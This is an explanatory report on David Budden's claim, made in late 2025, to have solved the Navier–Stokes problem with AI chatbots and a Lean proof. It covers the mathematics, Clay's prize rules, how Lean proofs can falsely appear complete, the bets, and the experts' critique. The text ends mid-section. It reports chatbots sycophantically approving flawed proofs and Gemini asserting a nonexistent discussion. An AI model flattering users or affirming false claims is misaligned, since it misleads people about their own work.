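# David Budden's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem with AI chatbots

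## The Navier–Stokes problem and how a proof of it is checked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Engineers and weather forecasters rely on them, but for well over a century nobody could prove that a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth and never reaches infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. David Budden, a former engineering director at Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025 that he had solved it with ChatGPT and other AI chatbots. But the question stayed open until September 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its systems had shown that a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, can form (Freiberger, 2026, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*).

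### The equations and Clay's four statements

Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton University, wrote the official description of the problem. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, starts from a fluid that fills all of space. At each point x and time t the fluid has a velocity u(x,t), which is an arrow with three components, and a pressure p(x,t), which is a single number. Two equations govern them:

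∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇·u = 0

The first equation is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed spot, and (u·∇)u is the additional rate of change due to the parcel moving to places where the velocity is different. Doubling the velocity quadruples this second term, and most of the difficulty comes from it, since it can squeeze motion into smaller and smaller regions.

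The right-hand side contains the forces. The term νΔu is friction, where ν is the viscosity and Δu compares the velocity at a point with the average velocity around it. This term pulls each parcel of fluid toward the velocity of its neighbors, which smooths out sharp differences. The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, meaning that as much flows into any small region as flows out of it. The pressure has to adjust everywhere at once to maintain this balance. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* compares this to a swimming pool, where a person diving in at one end lifts a buoy at the other. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

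Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Two assert regularity, meaning that smooth starting data always give a flow that stays smooth for all time. The other two assert breakdown, or blowup, meaning that some flow develops infinite speed or another singularity in finite time. Each pair has one statement for all of space and one for a periodic box, a cube in which fluid leaving through one face re-enters through the opposite one.

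| Statement | Where | What it asserts | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever | Zero |
| B | Periodic box | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever | Zero |
| C | All of space | For some smooth starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever | Allowed |
| D | Periodic box | For some smooth starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever | Allowed |

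For the problem on all of space, the starting velocity and all its derivatives must fall off faster than any power of the distance, and the force must decay just as fast in space and time. A solution counts only if it is infinitely differentiable and its total kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound.

As the last column of the table shows, A and B concern a fluid with no external force, while C and D let the solver choose the force. An unforced blowup on all of space would prove C, since zero is a permitted force, and would also refute A. A blowup that needs a force would still prove C and give just as good a claim to the prize, but A could still be true, because blowup might occur only under a carefully designed force.

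### Why conservation of energy was not enough

Mathematicians settled the easier cases long ago. The analogues of A and B hold in two dimensions. In three dimensions, A and B hold if the starting velocity is small enough, and for any starting velocity they hold for a short time whose length depends on that velocity. The remaining case is large starting velocities over long times. Fefferman notes that if a viscous flow breaks down at some time T, its velocity becomes unbounded near T, so proving that the maximum speed stays finite would prove regularity.

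The best general tool falls short of this. Multiply the first equation by u at every point and add up the result over all of space. When there is no outside force, the transport term and the pressure term both drop out, because in an incompressible fluid they only move energy from place to place. What remains is the energy identity:

½ ∫ |u(x,T)|² dx + ν ∫₀ᵀ ∫ |∇u(x,t)|² dx dt = ½ ∫ |u₀(x)|² dx

The first term is the kinetic energy at time T, the second is the energy that friction has used up by then, and the right side is the energy at the start, when the velocity was u₀. The square root of ∫ |u|² dx is the L2 norm of the velocity, so the identity bounds this norm for all time.

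The energy identity limits the fluid's total energy, but it doesn't rule out the maximum speed growing without limit. A ball of fluid with radius r and speed V has energy of about V²r³. If the ball shrinks while its speed grows like 1/r, its speed goes to infinity but its energy falls in proportion to r.

The equations themselves have a symmetry that makes the gap exact. Take any unforced solution u with pressure p, pick a number λ greater than 1, and define

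u_λ(x,t) = λu(λx, λ²t), p_λ(x,t) = λ²p(λx, λ²t).

This is the same flow, shrunk by a factor λ in space and sped up. It solves the equations too, because every term in the first equation picks up the same factor, λ³. Its maximum speed is λ times that of the original. For the energy, squaring the velocity gives λ², and shrinking the volume in three dimensions gives 1/λ³, so

∫ |u_λ|² dx = (1/λ) ∫ |u|² dx.

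When λ is 1,000, the copy moves a thousand times as fast but has a thousandth of the energy. The energy bound therefore gives the least control at small scales, where a singularity would form. Pham (2019) expresses the same scaling in powers of length, with velocity having dimension −1 and the squared L2 energy having dimension 1. In two dimensions, the volume factor is 1/λ², which cancels the λ² from the squared velocity, so the energy bound is equally strong at all scales.

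Every condition known to prevent a singularity is at best unchanged by the rescaling, while mathematicians could prove only bounds that scale like the energy. The mathematician Grujić calls this mismatch the "scaling gap", and it is why specialists describe the three-dimensional problem as supercritical.

The obstacle posed by supercriticality was long a rule of thumb, until Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved a precise version of it. Tao (2014), in *Finite Time Blowup for an Averaged Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equation*, replaced the transport and pressure terms with a chosen average of themselves over rotations, changes of scale and some filtering of frequencies. The altered equation obeys the same energy identity, and its nonlinear term satisfies at least as many of the standard estimates as the original. Tao then built a smooth solution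 of it that blows up in finite time. An argument that uses only the energy identity and those standard estimates therefore cannot prove regularity, because it would also prove it for the altered equation, where it is false. The energy method does work if the friction is made much stronger by replacing −Δ with (−Δ)^α, where α is at least 5/4, the power at which the energy stops shrinking under the matching rescaling.

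Tao's theorem lets readers quickly test a new regularity proof by looking for the step that uses something the true equation has and the averaged one lacks. According to a 2014 article in Scientific American, purported proofs of regularity were appearing every few months, each with a fatal flaw.

Work on weak solutions, which satisfy the equations only on average and need not be smooth, had ruled out some possibilities but had not settled the problem. Jean Leray proved that such solutions always exist. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later showed that the singular points of these solutions must be very sparse, so no singularity can persist over an interval of time, even if it moves. Fefferman thought standard methods looked inadequate and that the problem probably needed "some deep, new ideas".

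### What Clay requires before it pays

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board adopted in September 2018, requires more than a correct proof for the prize. A solution must first appear in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a mathematics publication of worldwide repute with a named editorial board and refereeing by experts in the field. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. It must also answer the exact question stated in the official description, not a closely related one. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof in either direction is eligible.

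Only then does the institute decide whether to look closely, and if it does, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. The institute may also include in the award someone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution. It accepts no direct submissions and will not respond to demands that it recognize a result. It can relax the requirements on the outlet if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct, but the rules contain no shortcut for a computer-checked proof. A correct proof published in a journal in December 2025 could have earned the money in December 2027 at the earliest.

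### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, can do some of the referees' work in minutes. The user writes a formal statement, which is a theorem in Lean's language, and then a proof of it. A small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and the stated axioms. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already proved in Lean.

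People say that a file compiles when the kernel accepts it. A large, impressive-looking file can compile and still prove very little, for several reasons.

One is the word "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. People use it to get the outline right before filling in the steps. Lean prints a warning and carries on as if the step were proved. The marker uses an axiom named sorryAx, from which any statement follows. The warning can be easy to miss because it appears only on the theorem with the gap, not on later theorems that depend on it. In the editor, those later theorems still get the blue double check mark that signals success.

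Lean also lets its user declare any statement true without proof, as an explicit axiom, and it cannot check whether the axioms are consistent with one another. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, gives a two-line example that Lean accepts. The first line declares a false statement as an axiom, and the second uses it to prove that 2 equals 5.

A bad axiom would be harder to notice in a long proof about fluids. An author could declare the one hard estimate as an axiom and correctly derive regularity from it. The file would then contain no errors and no "sorry", even though the hard estimate was never proved.

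The command native_decide is a milder case. It runs compiled code and trusts the output to settle a claim that a finite computation can decide, for example that the whole numbers up to 1,000 add up to 500,500. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds an axiom, because the proof then depends on Lean's entire compiler being correct. In the versions current in late 2025 the axiom was called Lean.trustCompiler; later versions record a separate axiom for each such calculation. The command cannot settle the Navier–Stokes problem directly, because no finite computation can check every smooth flow over all time. At most it could check a numerical inequality within a longer argument.

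All of these can be detected with the command "#print axioms", followed by a theorem's name, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A finished proof in ordinary mathematics should depend on at most three, named propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound, which are standard parts of Lean's logic. If the list includes sorryAx, the proof is incomplete. If it includes an unfamiliar name, the proof is only as reliable as that assumption.

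No command detects a misformalization, a formal statement that differs from the mathematical one its author intended. If someone writes statement A in Lean but forgets to require that the solution start from the given velocity u₀, a fluid at rest, with u and p equal to zero everywhere, satisfies all the remaining conditions, and "regularity" has a proof a few lines long. If someone writes statement C but leaves out the rule that the starting velocity must die away at large distances, the fluid can start as a uniform wind blowing through all of space. That wind has infinite energy, so no solution with bounded energy exists, and "breakdown" is just as easy to prove. Lean would rightly accept both proofs. Careful authors can make such mistakes too. An erratum to Fefferman's official description adds the condition that in the periodic case the pressure, like the velocity, must repeat from box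 to box. Without it, a pressure that slopes steadily across space could push the whole fluid along and act as a hidden outside force.

The current Lean manual acknowledges this limit. It distinguishes "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may mislead the reader or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second class. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a file containing only the statement to be proved. The tool then checks that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement, including the underlying definitions, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. In the strictest mode, several independently written kernels must accept it. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the trusted statement and decide whether it means what it should. For the Navier–Stokes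 problem, that statement is about a page of definitions, so checking it is far less work than refereeing a hundred-page proof.

### Where things stood in late 2025

By then there were good reasons to think that AI might soon help solve the problem, mainly a collaboration between Google DeepMind and mathematicians including Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The Spanish newspaper El País ran an article about it in June 2025. Nguyễn (2025), in *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, posted the link on the Lean users' chat forum, where Leni Aniva answered, "I'll believe it when I see it." The creator of a market on the prediction site Manifold, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, said that the same article called a solution "imminent" and that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in January that one would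 come within a year to a year and a half. Traders there were less sure, giving the team a 22% chance in a copy of the page saved on December 16, 2025.

In September, the team published its results in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025). They were looking for unstable blowups, which occur only if the starting flow is exactly right, because the slightest disturbance steers the fluid away from the singularity. Ordinary simulations therefore tend to miss them, but mathematicians expect that any blowup of the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations in a fluid without walls would be unstable.

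They looked for self-similar blowups, in which the flow keeps the same shape as it shrinks toward a point. In suitable coordinates, this shape stands still, so they could search for one fixed shape and the rate at which it shrinks instead of following the flow through time. They represented the shape with a small neural network of at most tens of thousands of parameters, and trained it to reduce the residual, the amount by which the shape fails to satisfy the equations. For the simplest of their three systems, a one-dimensional model, the residual fell to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic and small enough to support a rigorous computer-assisted proof. Wang and Blackwell (2025), in *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics*, compared the project's largest errors to getting the Earth's diameter wrong by a few centimeters.

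In each of the other two systems, the team found one stable blowup and three unstable ones. One system describes flow through porous material. The other, the Boussinesq equations, behaves almost exactly like the three-dimensional Euler equations for a fluid that swirls around an axis inside a cylinder. The shrinking rates followed a simple pattern that suggested there were more blowups, each more unstable than the last. This made the work relevant to the Clay problem because a more unstable blowup happens faster, and if it is fast enough, friction may not have time to stop it. One proposed route to a Navier–Stokes blowup was therefore to find a sequence of ever more unstable Euler blowups and treat viscosity as a small correction.

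The team was still a long way from solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Its results were very precise numerical candidates, most of them without a proof, and none was for the Navier–Stokes equations. Even for the Euler equations, the team needed the cylinder's wall, and Wang and colleagues named the case without a boundary as a key remaining challenge. Physics World nonetheless reported the work in November 2025 as significant progress toward the prize problem. Later evidence was discouraging for this route. In February 2026, Vlad Vicol of New York University and two other mathematicians showed that practically any Euler blowup with symmetry around an axis would disappear once friction was added back, as Scientific American reported. In late August 2026, Brown University (2026) still credited Gómez-Serrano's AI search only with singularities in related equations.

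The DeepMind work is also weak evidence that a chatbot could have solved the problem in 2025. People who had worked on fluid singularities for years directed it, using small, purpose-built networks trained on one equation at a time. These networks had almost nothing in common with the large language models behind ChatGPT. Budden is not one of the paper's 22 authors.

Mathematicians had a new reason to distrust announcements about language models. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Erdős problems are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks them on a website. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then made a stronger claim. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that he posted that GPT-5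 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom personally did not know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and Sellke's wording was close to accurate, but Weil had presented a literature search as ten discoveries. Weil deleted the post. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", according to Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. Hassabis's own company was by then the favorite to solve the Navier–Stokes problem with AI.

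## December 2025: the announcement and the $45,000 in bets

Budden made his announcement around the weekend of December 20, 2025, two months after the Erdős episode. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to popularize Lean, later said that people gave the claim some extra credence because they knew that DeepMind was working on Navier–Stokes and that Budden had once been associated with the company. Buzzard said "it all fell apart within a few hours".

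Buzzard was writing on the Lean users' chat forum, in a thread that opened on January 2, 2026. Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, had asked where to find the forum's discussion of the proof, because Google's chatbot Gemini had repeatedly and wrongly claimed that there was one. Most of the argument had taken place on X, formerly Twitter, and the forum's regulars saw little to discuss until Budden produced the Lean file he had promised. The thread's account of December therefore consists mostly of recollections by people who had followed his posts.

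### Budden's background

Learning Library's *Preventing LLM-Induced Psychosis at Work*, the transcript of a video about chatbots in the workplace, describes Budden as a former director of engineering at DeepMind and the founder and chief executive of a startup. It gives no dates for the DeepMind job. It calls the startup "Pingu", but that name may be wrong, because the transcript is machine-made and spells Budden's surname several ways.

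*Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (2020), a paper by DeepMind employees, cites two earlier papers that Budden co-authored, from 2019 and 2020. Both are about gated linear networks, a type of neural network in which each unit learns on its own, without an error signal sent back through the whole network. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence, co-authored both papers and later bet against Budden's proof.

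Business News' short profile *David Budden* is probably about the same man, although it doesn't mention DeepMind. The man it describes has a PhD in computer vision and artificial intelligence, won a robot soccer world championship in 2014 and was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT.

Budden's career in machine learning is solid, but none of it is in partial differential equations, the field the Navier–Stokes problem belongs to. The extra credence therefore rested on a weak inference. Budden had worked for the company that was trying to solve the problem, but no one has shown that he worked with the people trying to solve it. Eric Wieser, a contributor to Mathlib, reminded the forum that Budden's name was not on the singularity paper.

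### What he promised

The speaker in the Learning Library video gives the fullest account of the announcement. Over that weekend, Budden published equations produced with ChatGPT 5.2, along with what he called a Lean proof, and said a full proof would follow. The transcript gives the promised date as "December first", which had already passed. The intended date may have been December 31, which sounds similar and would match the deadline of his $10,000 bet.

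Budden had in effect committed himself to both a paper, which the bet called for, and a complete Lean file, which people on X and on the Lean forum were waiting for. Jason Rute, a researcher in AI and theorem proving who had looked at the code Budden released, thought Budden had never had anything resembling a working Lean proof, and described his public claims to have one as "ambitious promises to deliver". Rute based this partly on Budden's remarks about writing all the code at the last minute. If Rute is right, Budden announced the Lean proof before it existed and expected to produce it within days.

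It is unconfirmed which of Clay's four statements Budden meant to prove. Freeman understood the claim to be that the equation is "well behaved", which would mean regularity (statement A or B). But this is a newcomer's secondhand summary, and nobody in the thread quoted Budden. The bet doesn't settle the question either, because it mentions only "a solution" and Clay accepts a proof in either direction.

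Anyone judging the claim in December would have had good reason to ask whether Budden was claiming to prove regularity or blowup. Readers could have quickly tested a regularity proof against Tao's averaged equation. Such a proof would also have contradicted what the DeepMind team was hoping to find, which was blowups. Anyone who believed Budden because of DeepMind's work would have been believing the opposite of what that work suggested.

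### The one bet with known terms

Budden's public bets totaled $45,000, but the terms of only one, for $10,000, are on record in any detail. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who posts on the Lean forum, copied its main clause into the thread. It gave Budden until the end of 2025 to "upload a paper to arXiv.org" that solved the problem. According to a summary by Mirek Olšák, another Lean user, the Clay Mathematics Institute also had to recognize that paper as a solution.

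Two opponents are known by name. *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), a market on Manifold, refers to Budden's "bet with Marcus Hutter and Isaac King". It gives no sums and leaves unclear whether the two men shared one bet or made separate ones. Presumably at least one of them took the other side of the $10,000 bet, but neither the market page nor the thread confirms this. For the other $35,000, neither page gives the split between opponents, the odds or a deadline. Apart from Clay's role in the $10,000 bet, neither page names a judge for any of the bets.

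There may have been smaller offers as well. On January 2, Wieser suggested that "engaging with Budden at the right time" could bring someone a $10,000 reward, or at least a $1,000 donation to charity, even if it was a poor use of an academic's time. Wieser didn't explain where either figure came from.

### The argument over "upload"

The first condition led to a small dispute. arXiv is a server where researchers post papers before journals referee them. Moderators look at each paper before it appears, and an author who is new to a field may need an endorsement from someone established in it. Some of Chow's own submissions had been stuck in moderation for weeks, and he had sometimes struggled to find an endorser in a field where he seldom published. He wondered whether the bet might collapse for the "silly" reason that the moderators rejected Budden's paper.

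Ruben Van de Velde asked whether the terms required uploading in 2025 or publication in 2025. Chow saw no difficulty if Budden started the upload in December and the paper appeared in January. Olšák thought Budden could still win if arXiv rejected a correct solution and he then published it elsewhere and got Clay's recognition for it. Chow answered that the word in the bet was "upload", not "submit", and that a paper that never appears on arXiv has arguably never been uploaded to it.

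Olšák's reading fits the purpose of the bet better. Clay requires publication in a refereed outlet, so a winning proof had to appear somewhere other than arXiv anyway. The upload could only serve as evidence that Budden had the proof by the end of 2025, and a dated submission that the moderators rejected would be nearly as good for that. But Chow's reading is closer to the ordinary sense of the word, and a loser with $10,000 at stake might well insist on it.

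The second condition caused less debate but is odder. Budden would lose at midnight on December 31, 2025 if he had uploaded nothing, but he needed Clay's recognition to win. The two-year wait meant that could not happen before December 2027, and refereeing a long proof of a famous problem would probably have added a year or more.

A third possibility was that Budden would upload a bad paper on time. Clay's rules don't require it to announce that a proof has failed, so it would probably have stayed silent. Unless the full terms included a cutoff date or a judge, his opponents could have waited indefinitely without clearly winning. The market on DeepMind's own team, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, avoided this problem because it required only agreement among experts in the field, not journal publication or the prize.

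### What the traders expected

The Manifold market on Budden's claim was open by December 21. Traders there use play money, and they were betting on how the claim would turn out, with six possible answers. A copy of the page saved on December 24 has these prices:

| Outcome | Price | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | 35% | No complete Lean proof that compiles by the end of January 2026 |
| Incomplete proof | 31% | The file compiles but relies on "sorry", an unproven axiom or missing lemmas |
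| Wrong problem | 24% | The file compiles but its formal statement is trivial, already solved or otherwise not the real one |
| Mathematical error or other issue | 6% | Any other failure |
| Lean bug | 3% | A bug in Lean itself makes the proof invalid |
| Correct | 2% | Mathematicians accept it as a solution |

The prices add up to 101% because of rounding. Traders thought a bug in Lean slightly more likely than a correct proof. They gave Budden about a two-in-three chance of publishing something that compiled, but the prices imply only about a 3% chance that it would be right if he did.

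The gap between 31% for an incomplete proof and 24% for the wrong problem is hard to interpret because the market's creator was still changing the rules that separated them. The creator first ruled that a wrong statement took precedence over an incomplete proof, since someone who proves the wrong statement has not attempted the real challenge. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician to whom Budden had sent one of his files, objected that the order should be reversed for practical reasons. He argued that anyone can find an extra axiom automatically, while checking a formal statement may take a lot of work, and that people tend to stop looking once they find the axiom. He pointed to a file Budden had already posted, which everyone agreed was invalid but whose statement, as far as Glazer could tell, nobody had checked. The creator then agreed that the answer would be "incomplete" if readers found an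 axiom and nobody verified the statement, and that an axiom added by native_decide would count too. Which of the two outcomes applied therefore depended partly on how much effort readers put into checking Budden's code.

The market was also small, apparently with 18 traders and 2,400 units of play money. Prices near zero tend to be too high in such a market. Someone sure the proof was wrong had to tie up about 98 units for weeks to earn two, so few people would bother to push the price from 2% to zero. The 2% is better read as "almost certainly not" than as a measured chance of one in fifty.

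The market and the $10,000 bet had slightly different conditions. A correct Lean proof posted in mid-January would have met the market's deadline but missed the bet's, yet the market's page describes "validated as correct" as the outcome in which Budden wins his bet. Winning the bet also required an upload by December 31 and Clay's recognition, so his chance of winning it was, if anything, lower than his chance of being right.

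### What a stake can show

Suppose that the $10,000 bet was at even odds, so that Budden stood to win or lose the same amount, and take the traders' 2% as his chance. On average he would gain

0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $10,000 = −$9,600.

If Budden had a 2% chance of winning, a fair bet would have required his opponent to put up $490,000 against his $10,000. At the same chance, if he bet the whole $45,000 at even odds, his expected loss was $43,200.

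Someone who makes a bet like this for the money must disagree with the traders. At even odds, a bettor expects to profit only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than one half. Budden's bets therefore suggest that he thought he would probably succeed.

But money is an odd motive here. Anyone with a correct proof already stood to receive $1 million from Clay, and another $10,000 would add 1% to that. Such a person might still bet to get others to read the proof, or for fun. Someone without a proof could also benefit from attention, especially someone with a new company. Olšák told the forum that "the common belief" was that Budden was nowhere near a solution and was using bold claims to draw attention to his startup. This was an opinion, and nobody in the thread offered evidence of Budden's motives or of any benefit to the company. The claim did attract journalists. On January 2, about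 two weeks after the announcement, one contacted Buzzard about what Buzzard called "this farce". Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician on the forum, was ignoring journalists' requests in the hope that the matter would go away.

Publicity can make a bet worthwhile even if the bettor expects to lose money on it. The table shows the average loss at even odds for bettors with different private estimates of their chances. The publicity would have to be worth at least that much for the bet to pay off.

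| Bettor's own estimate of winning | $10,000 stake | $45,000 stake | $1 million stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $9,600 | $43,200 | $960,000 |
| 25% | $5,000 | $22,500 | $500,000 |
| 45% | $1,000 | $4,500 | $100,000 |

A founder might easily value a few weeks of worldwide attention at $10,000, and perhaps at $45,000, so bets of this size are only moderate evidence of sincerity. They do rule out a claim made on a whim, if the bettor intends to pay.

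Even perfect sincerity would say little about whether the proof was right. Imagine 1,000 people who each announce a solution to a Millennium problem, of whom one is correct. Suppose that 200 of them, including the correct one, believe in their proofs strongly enough to stake money. Learning that someone has placed a bet then raises the chance that the proof is correct from one in 1,000 to one in 200. The stake has screened out the people who were bluffing, but 199 honest and mistaken ones remain. (The numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result, because people who are wrong about a proof usually don't know it.)

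In a well-known precedent from 1870, John Hampden, who believed that the Earth was flat, staked £500 against the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. Wallace demonstrated the curvature along a straight stretch of canal and the referee awarded him the money, but Hampden never accepted the result. Hampden's stake was good evidence that he meant what he said. The dispute also shows how important it is for both sides to agree beforehand on who decides, and least is known about this part of Budden's bets.

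### Chow's million-dollar proposal

On January 2, Chow suggested offering Budden a $1 million bet that he was wrong, though he admitted this might be "questionable ethically". An independent third party could use Lean to settle the bet. Lean users had been discussing how the software might one day be used to decide whether someone had solved a famous open problem, and Chow saw the bet as a chance to put those ideas into practice.

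The next day Chow suggested that a $1 million bet could pay for writing complete and principled standards of correctness for Lean users. Rute had argued that such standards were needed for smaller theorems that nobody looks at. These worried Rute more than a false proof of a Millennium problem, which the community would quickly scrutinize and refute. Chow replied that the publicity around a Millennium problem might be what it took to get the standards written. Budden would get attention and help with Lean in exchange for paying up when he lost. Chow thought he could probably find someone to put the other side's money in escrow, if Clay would act as the independent party.

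A stake of that size would have tested Budden's sincerity much better than $10,000. At a 2% chance of winning, the publicity would have to be worth $960,000 to make the bet worthwhile. But the plan had practical weaknesses. Clay is unlikely to have agreed to judge a private wager. Lean can check a proof only against a formal statement, so the parties would first have needed one that they and the experts accepted. The ethical problem is also worse than Chow's brief remark suggests. The plan raises the most money if Budden is sincere but mistaken, and that is also when taking $1 million from him is hardest to defend.

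Chow soon wrote that the more he read, the less confident he was that Budden had $1 million to spare. Nobody in the thread took the idea further.

### How the bets ended

There is no sign that Budden uploaded a paper in time. On January 3, Buzzard asked the others to stop debating the terms of a bet about "a non-existing arxiv paper", and nobody replied with a link to one. Two days later, Wieser quoted a post in which Budden swore at Lean and wrote "I endeavour to finalise this". He was still working on the Lean code after the paper's deadline. Under the terms Chow quoted, Budden lost the $10,000 bet unless he had submitted a paper in December that arXiv's moderators were holding or had rejected.

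A separate prediction market on whether anyone would solve a Millennium problem before the end of 2025 resolved to "no", according to Orrery's *Resolution Risk*. That result is almost no evidence about Budden's claim, because the market relied on Clay's website, and Clay's two-year wait meant it could not have recognized even a flawless proof from December by the end of the year.

Whether Budden conceded or paid anyone is unknown. The forum thread, archived on February 28, 2026, contains no report of a payment, and its last messages, from January 12, are about a feature of Lean's code editor. Hutter and King do not post in it.

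The December copy of the page doesn't show how the Manifold market resolved. The market was due to close on February 1, with an extension if mathematicians were still seriously reviewing a proof. According to Rute, only one of Budden's files had passed Lean's checks by January 3, and it was far from a complete proof. If nothing better appeared by the end of January, the market's creator would have to choose between the two favorites, "no proof", which covered partial snippets, and "incomplete proof", which covered files with missing lemmas. Budden's best file could have fit either description.

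## How the chatbots were used, and why mathematicians rejected the result

Several people looked at Budden's Lean files in December and described what was wrong with them. It is much less clear how Budden and the chatbots produced them. Budden discussed that mainly on X, and other people copied only small parts of what he said elsewhere.

### What Budden said and what others guessed

The speaker in the Learning Library video attributed Budden's equations to ChatGPT 5.2, apparently the Pro version, and said that Budden had shared some prompts asking the chatbot to check his work. In early January, Budden wrote that he was "fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs", which suggests that he was using large language models to write the Lean code and had no complaint about them.

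These details cover little of the workflow. The plural "LLMs" is consistent with Budden using several chatbots, but ChatGPT is the only one anyone reported him using for a particular task. It is unknown whether the main idea came from Budden or a chatbot, or whether he had one chatbot review another's work.

The written argument is also missing. Budden promised the full proof for later, so the equations he published in December were at most part of one. The Lean users discussed only his code, and the speaker in the video, who said he had no expertise in mathematics, didn't describe the equations. So the proof's strategy is unknown, as is the step where it fails, if the proof was developed enough to fail at a specific step.

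The speaker complained that Budden checked the output with "confirmatory" prompts rather than adversarial ones. A user who writes "Please check that this estimate completes the proof" shows the chatbot which answer they hope for, whereas one who writes "One step below is wrong, find it" is asking for a fault. Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. If a chatbot would approve a bad proof as readily as a good one, its approval is not evidence that the proof is correct, however often the user asks. An adversarial prompt may lead the chatbot to invent a fault in a correct proof, but a specific objection at least gives the user something to look up or calculate.

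Lean is a much better check, because its result doesn't depend on how the user words the request. The first Lean file Budden posted "puzzled" Olšák. It had so many errors that Olšák suspected nobody had tried to run it, and imagined that someone had just asked ChatGPT or Gemini to translate a mathematical document into Lean.

This was a reasonable guess, and the method itself was not disreputable. Rute (2025) noted on December 28, in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, that mathematicians were finding that AI tools could often turn an ordinary written proof into Lean, even for people who barely knew the language. But those mathematicians started with a proof, and they could see from Lean's response whether the translation had worked.

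### The files in order

On January 3, in Freeman's thread, Rute summarized everything Budden was known to have released: at least one screenshot, two files posted separately, and a file he had sent privately to Glazer and then tweeted about. The table combines Rute's summary with other forum members' reports.

| Item | Did it compile? | What readers found |
|---|---|---|
| First public file, around December 20 | No | Circular logic, many axioms and assumptions, many errors |
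| File sent privately to Glazer | Apparently not | No separate description |
| Later public file, after advice from Glazer | Yes | Some basic results, far from a full proof |
| Last screenshot, by January 3 | No | Many errors that Budden was still trying to fix |

The first public file was probably ns-lite.lean, which Budden had posted by December 23. Glazer cited it in the argument over the market's rules, and everyone agreed that it was invalid. That seems closer to Rute's description of the early files than to Rute's description of the later one.

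Rute didn't list the assumptions that made the early files circular. An author can assume the hard estimate without declaring it as an axiom, by making it the hypothesis of a theorem. An example is "If the fluid's speed stays below some fixed bound for all time, then the flow stays smooth for all time." This theorem is true, and proving it in Lean would take real work, but nobody knew how to prove that the speed stays bounded.

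Lean's command for listing axioms wouldn't reveal this, because the bound is a hypothesis in the theorem's statement and the command lists only assumptions declared outside it. A reader has to check the theorem's hypotheses to find the bound. Rute advised in December that an axiom might be acceptable if it isolated an important published result that was too hard to redo in Lean, but that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

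The file that compiled was an improvement. According to Olšák, even Budden said it contained just some basic results. Olšák didn't know enough about differential equations to judge how hard they had been to formalize. Rute thought none of Budden's code looked very complicated.

The proof in the last screenshot may have been further from finished than it looked. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that seems to be about Budden, although it calls him only "our protagonist", explains why. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing what the program is supposed to do. Someone repairing a proof has to leave the theorem as it is, so a stubborn error may mean that the theorem is false or that the approach cannot prove it. The post presents this as lore among practitioners, without data. It fits Budden's case, where the ten remaining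 errors might have been ten typing mistakes or one missing idea that showed up in ten places.

Broken Lean files for famous problems had come up on the forum before. In July 2025, Sweeney (2025) asked in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* about a supposed proof of a well-known problem about whole numbers. Michael Rothgang answered that the project's description looked as if a language model had written it, and that a proof of only 140 lines "cannot be true".

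### A true inequality and the wrong command

The best-known error in Budden's first file concerned a single number. The file reportedly contained this line:

`have h_exp : Real.exp (-2) < 0.14 := by native_decide`

It states that e⁻² is less than 0.14. This is true, since e⁻² is about 0.1353, but native_decide cannot prove it.

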